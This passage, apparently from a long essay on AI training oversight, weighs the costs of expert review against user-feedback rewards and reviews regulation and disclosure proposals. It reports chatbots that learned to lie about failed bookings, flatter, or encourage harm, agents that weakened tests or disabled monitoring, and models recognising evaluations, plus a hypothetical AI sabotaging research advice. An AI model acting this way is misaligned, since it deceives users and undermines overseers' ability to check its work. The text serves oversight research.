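The argument fails for faults that users don't notice, such as a security hole or a test the agent weakened to make it pass. Such code stays in place, and Cursor judges its progress partly by the share of edits that stay in place. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour, so a fault that appears months later doesn't affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect that users will soon leave agents working for hours and then judge the complete result. That feedback should show more clearly whether the result is useful, but users will also have much more of the agent's work to inspect.

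*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to deceive and manipulate users. In one simulation, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Simulated users reacted badly to hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug abuse or violence in users who responded well to encouragement. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

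The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

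Language models played all the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. Later results with real people were similar but less extreme. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, and OpenAI's learned to flatter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Such conversations were a small minority, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage them, so replacing users' reactions with a somewhat better signal may not be enough.

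Careful review of a random sample would solve some of these problems at little cost. If the chatbot misbehaves in 2% of conversations, an expert has to read about 555 of them to estimate that share to within 30%. At $56 per half-hour review, this costs about $31,000. The expert also needs information that the user lacks. An expert who reads only the chat will believe that the booking succeeded, but will spot the lie in seconds if they can also see the booking system's error message.

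### Whether cost was the reason

OpenAI had already paid for its testers' opinion, so overruling them saved no money on review. Following their advice would have meant delaying a version that users liked and came back to. The formula for overhead does not account for such a delay. A company can employ a strong overseer for a tiny share of its budget and still ignore its verdict when it conflicts with a commercial measure.

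Meta's researchers give a different reason for training on hearts. They argue that paid experts who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Cost is unlikely to have been decisive, since even at $1.25 each, a million judgements by general raters would have cost only $1.25 million.

Cursor's developers say that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, and that using real users solves this problem. The volume of feedback also matters for Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day. Buying a rating for each request, even at 60 cents, would cost $240 million a day, which no company could pay.

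These cases don't show how often user signals prevail over careful review. OpenAI's decision became public because the flattery was so obvious, while Meta and Cursor chose to publish methods that had worked for them. If testers at some company stop a launch, outsiders will probably never hear of it. Cursor's developers called their approach to Tab unusual and said most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers.

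Besides using thumbs-ups, OpenAI has people read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve its models, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). A reader with enough time can notice flattery that the user enjoyed, but this will change the model only if OpenAI gives the reader's judgement more weight than the user's thumbs-up.

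## What would make amplified oversight common

A developer is more likely to pay for an amplified overseer if each judgement is cheap, training needs few judgements, they arrive quickly, and the developer gains little by skipping them. Better learning methods and cheaper AI could reduce the price, the number needed and the wait. Customers, courts and regulators mostly affect how much a developer gains by skipping the judgements.

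### Learning from fewer rewards

In the comments on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, a reader imagines giving the reward model's job to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For each reward, digital copies of the entire staff would spend a subjective week deciding what it should be. They would have a transcript of the agent's work, records of their earlier decisions and tools for inspecting the agent's internal state.

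If the staff were twenty people working 40 hours each, one reward would cost $88,800 at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour. Ten million rewards would cost $888 billion, but a thousand would cost $89 million, which the largest companies could pay. According to the same thread, a developer can spend more on each reward if the AI needs fewer of them to learn.

The extreme case in the thread is an AI that learns as efficiently as a child. In the example, a company has a digital copy of the mathematician John von Neumann at the age of five and must raise him to be a well-meaning adult. The company could afford the equivalent of a hundred teachers for this one pupil. But the teachers might struggle much more once his work became hard to check. If he advised the Manhattan Project, they might not notice subtle errors he had put in his advice to sabotage the project.

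Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far a developer can reduce the number of careful judgements used in training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A larger Claude model acted as the expert and wrote a detailed assessment of everything it judged. When the expert judged every attempt, training used on the order of 100,000 judgements.

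In the version that used fewer expert judgements, a reward model about as capable as the agent graded the attempts. Every few hundred updates, the researchers collected expert assessments of the agent's latest work and trained the reward model to imitate them. Haiku improved as much as before with a tenth of the expert judgements. Qwen needed a third of the judgements to improve as much as before, but a twentieth gave it about 80% of that improvement. When the researchers didn't correct the reward model this way and stopped training once results began to get worse, Haiku got 39% of the improvement and Qwen 8%.

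In the story-writing experiments, the expert's comments were more useful than the scores. Reward models trained only on scores went wrong within 200 updates of each correction, while those trained only on comments did as well as those trained on both. This is a reason to pay for slower judgements, so that reviewers have time to explain their verdicts instead of only giving a score.

The method also reduces waiting. In the earlier example, 1,000 updates that each waited three hours for a review took four months. Ye and Benton collected new assessments of Haiku's work every 250 updates. On that schedule, 1,000 updates would involve four waits, or 12 hours in total if the company had enough reviewers. If 100 reviewers shared 1,500 three-hour reviews per round, each round would take 45 working hours.

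Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a similar saving with a different method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They had a model write 16 answers to each prompt, and a hundred small predictors estimated which of any two answers a person would prefer. The algorithm then selected for judgement the pair on which these estimates differed most. For example, if the task is to classify the tone of a comment, a choice between "positive" and "neutral" is informative, but a choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" is not, because both answers mean the same thing.

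With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched a version of RLHF that used 200,000 collected before training began. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons could replace a billion, but their experiments used at most about 200,000. Slow feedback would also hold up training, because the method updates the model after every 64 comparisons. Collecting 20,000 comparisons would take about 313 batches, and a three-hour wait for each would add up to 39 days.

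Both experiments used AIs in place of human judges. In the DeepMind experiment, a reward model trained on real people's ratings simulated the raters and also scored the results. The saving therefore applies to ordinary preferences and may not carry over to the conclusions of a long review. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people without AI help. Ye and Benton's expert was stronger than the agent by design, but developers of the most advanced models can't assume they will have a stronger overseer. The expert's taste in research is also doubtful, given that models did poorly in *TASTE*, which Benton co-wrote.

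It is unclear how much developers gain by choosing carefully which attempts to judge. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a rule that favours cases where the reward model is uncertain and which lead towards situations the model currently scores highly. In the paper's experiments, this rule needed fewer labels than competing rules. Ye and Benton tried two ways of picking informative attempts when they wrote instructions for the reward model, and neither worked better than random choice. A rule based on uncertainty will also miss any trick that the reward model confidently overrates.

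More efficient learning does not make rare hacks easier to find. Measuring a hack that occurs in 0.01% of attempts still takes about 110,000 random checks. If a training run shrinks from ten million attempts to one million, the share of attempts that must be checked rises from about 1% to 11%. An agent that learns from fewer rewards will presumably also learn a hack from fewer mistaken rewards. And a company may keep the money it saves, or spend it on training for more tasks, instead of improving the remaining judgements.

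### Cheaper AI labour

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell less than the token count did. It fell to about a third in eight months, a rate that would bring it to about a fifth in a year.

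Most of the $2,583 cost of Hugh's review is for AI help, so the review might become cheap very quickly. The table shows how its price depends on which assistants he uses. It assumes that an attempt by the newest agent still costs $7.50, because developers spend their savings on making the agent more capable.

| Hugh's assistants | 300 queries | Review, with three hours of an expert | Review, in attempts |
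|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as the agent | $2,250 | $2,583 | 344 |
| One year behind | $225–450 | $558–783 | 74–104 |
| Two years behind | $23–90 | $356–423 | 47–56 |

The review gets cheaper only because the assistants fall behind the agent. But the amplified-overseer condition requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows, and an older assistant may not be able to work out what that is. Assistants as capable as the agent cost about as much per query as the agent does per attempt, so 300 queries would still cost about as much as 300 attempts however far prices fell. If both prices fell to a fifth, an attempt would cost $1.50 and the review would cost $783, as much as 522 attempts, because the expert's wages would not have fallen.

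Cheaper AI therefore helps meet the condition only if the assistants get better at finding faults as quickly as the agent gets better at producing faults that are hard to find. In that case, a developer can use assistants strong enough for the job and still benefit from the lower price. Oversight might also take fewer queries or less of the expert's time.

There are signs that this ability is lagging. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities, according to a November 2026 post by Alexa Pan on the Redwood Research blog. Pan finds this concerning, though she thinks the model is unlikely to be pursuing ambitious goals of its own. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Brittleness is especially harmful in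 an assistant that helps set rewards, because the agent has millions of attempts to find the assistant's weaknesses.

A developer could use the savings to ask older assistants many more questions, but the returns may diminish. In July 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Agents were more cost-effective than people only up to total budgets of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent progress of two older models disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Reviewing an agent's work is a different task, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that ten times as many queries would not make a review ten times as thorough.

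The price of an attempt is uncertain too. A 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog estimated it at 10 cents to $1 for hard programming tasks, with 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. A reader replied that companies probably want closer to 10,000 attempts. At $1 per attempt, Hugh's review would cost $633. One review per task would add 633% to the cost of a task with 100 attempts, but about 6% to the cost of a task with 10,000.

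### Work with no cheap measure

For some work, developers may have no basis for rewards except judgement. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a company that wants its AI to speed up AI research over the long term. The company can't wait for the final result, so it rewards what looks like progress. Its rivals don't have final results either, so they can't gain an advantage by training on them.

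This weakens the incentive to skip judgement altogether, but a rival can still save money by using a hurried reviewer or a cheap AI judge. Mallen and Shlegeris expect rewards that encourage the intended behaviour to become harder to design as companies train on more difficult tasks. The shift to harder tasks, which makes judgement necessary, may therefore also make good judgement more expensive.

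### Customers and courts

Customers can discourage careless training by measuring reliability. Suppose a careful review would prevent a certain fault. A developer who considers only money will skip the review if

S > d × L,

where S is the cost of the review, d is the probability that somebody discovers the fault and traces it to the developer, and L is what the developer then loses. In the earlier illustration, 110,000 half-hour reviews cost $6.1 million. If the developer would lose $100 million in sales, those reviews are worth buying once d exceeds about 6%. With Hugh's reviews, the same number of checks costs $284 million, so they would not be worth buying even if discovery were certain.

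A large customer can increase d by giving agents tasks with hidden traps, as Gray Swan did, or by inspecting a sample of their work months later. It can increase L with a contract that withholds part of the payment until the inspection, or requires a refund if the agent concealed a mistake. Such terms would help most with faults that users don't notice at the time.

Developers may respond by training for the inspection. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that a company that keeps finding bad behaviour in its evaluations may end up training on something very similar to them. The model may then learn to behave well in evaluations, or to recognise them. They think Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them to some extent. Inspecting real work is harder to game, but the customer needs reviewers who can find the faults, so it has to pay for some of the oversight that the developer skipped.

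Legal liability can also make developers pay for harm to people who are not their customers. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots' sycophantic and delusional answers. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports that they described sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, including by tailoring answers to exploit human evaluators. This is close to a definition of reward hacking against a human rater. The attorneys general argued that such answers may already violate state laws, which require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* says the letter threatened civil and criminal prosecution.

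The attorneys general cited several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers. They demanded safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings, and asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They also wanted companies to separate safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue (Friedman, *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, 2025). That separation might have changed OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

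But the letter has no legal force of its own, and a company can meet some of the demands without changing how it trains models, for example by adding a warning label, which costs much less than expert review. Lawyers also have to connect a specific harm to a specific answer. A family with the chat history may be able to do that, but the victims of a security hole may never learn that an AI wrote the code. None of the demands described here would make a company disclose its training rewards or meet a minimum standard for the overseers who set them.

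### What regulators require

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, about five times the $284 million cost of those reviews. A fine that large could make skipping the reviews more expensive than doing them, but only if the law requires them.

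The EU's AI Act does not require providers to publish the rewards they use in training or the weight of each. The closest it comes is Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that providers must give the authorities on request, including the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The Commission could use this wording to ask for every reward and its weight, but the annex does not mention either, and the documentation is not public. The Act also sets no minimum standard for the people or AIs that judge a model during training. Its article on human oversight covers people who supervise high-risk systems in use.

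Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a voluntary declaration. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, according to *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to provide adequate resources and independent oversight for their internal governance. None of this requires them to disclose training signals or to use an overseer of any particular strength. The French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

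Governments could still build on two of its promises. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and those results could include figures about training oversight. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If an authority adopted a minimum standard for overseers, companies that had signed would find it awkward to object.

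### What developers could disclose

Even specialists have trouble finding out how companies train their models. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Buck Shlegeris wrote on the Redwood Research blog that they did not know whether Google intentionally trains on its models' written reasoning, although Gemini 4's safety report seemed to mention it in passing. Alec Harris, discussing OpenAI agents that had disabled their monitoring, criticised the lack of transparency about which cases reach a human reviewer.

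The table lists four proposed disclosures that would help outsiders test the amplified-overseer condition. The last column describes usual practice in system cards, the safety reports companies publish with their models.

| Proposed disclosure | What outsiders could learn | Usual practice in system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Source and weight of each reward | Whether cheap signals can outweigh careful judgement | Broad types of feedback, without weights |
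| Checking rate | How much of the training a strong overseer sees | Not reported |
| Time and AI help per judgement | Whether reviewers are hurried | Not reported |
| Share of planted errors that the overseer catches | Whether the overseer can recognise faults | Not reported, though many cards give the finished model's rates of cheating or sycophancy |

A reward's weight is hard to interpret without the range of its scores. A thumbs-up reward with a weight of 0.1 and scores from 0 to 10 can affect training as much as a main reward with a weight of 1 and scores from 0 to 1. Developers should report how much each reward contributes to the differences in total reward between attempts. They should also say whose judgements each reward model learned from, because a reward labelled "helpfulness" may come from three-minute ratings. Meta's researchers published the weights they gave to hearts, helpfulness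 and safety, so companies can evidently share such details.

When developers report the checking rate, they should separate random checks from checks on suspicious attempts, because only random checks show how often the cheap signal is wrong overall. They should also report more than the average review time. If nine reviews in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes four and a half hours, the average is about 30 minutes even though most reviews are hurried.

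The most direct way to test the overseer would be to plant errors. An auditor would add known errors to some attempts, much as contractors inserted bugs for the CriticGPT experiments, and count how many the overseer finds. If the overseer catches around 80% of them, about 250 planted errors are enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points. This would cost about $14,000 with half-hour reviews, or $650,000 with Hugh's reviews.

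The result matters for training as well as for public trust. Suppose the overseer catches 80% of the hacks it checks and rates those 0, and the developer scales up the corrections to make up for rare checks. A hack that gets a reward of 1 when unchecked then earns 0.2 on average, instead of the 0 it would earn if the overseer caught every hack it checked. An agent that can't do the task honestly still gains by cheating, unless the overseer rates the hacks it catches at −0.25 or lower.

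Overseers may find planted errors easier to spot than the faults an agent learns to hide, and they may check more carefully if they know about the test. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, include tricks that agents have learned in earlier training runs, and mix them with ordinary work. The test still would not measure how well overseers catch faults that nobody has thought of.

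Companies may object that publishing exact reward weights would help their competitors. They could give the exact weights to the auditor in confidence and publish only ranges, which would still show whether users' clicks account for 1% of the training signal or half of it.
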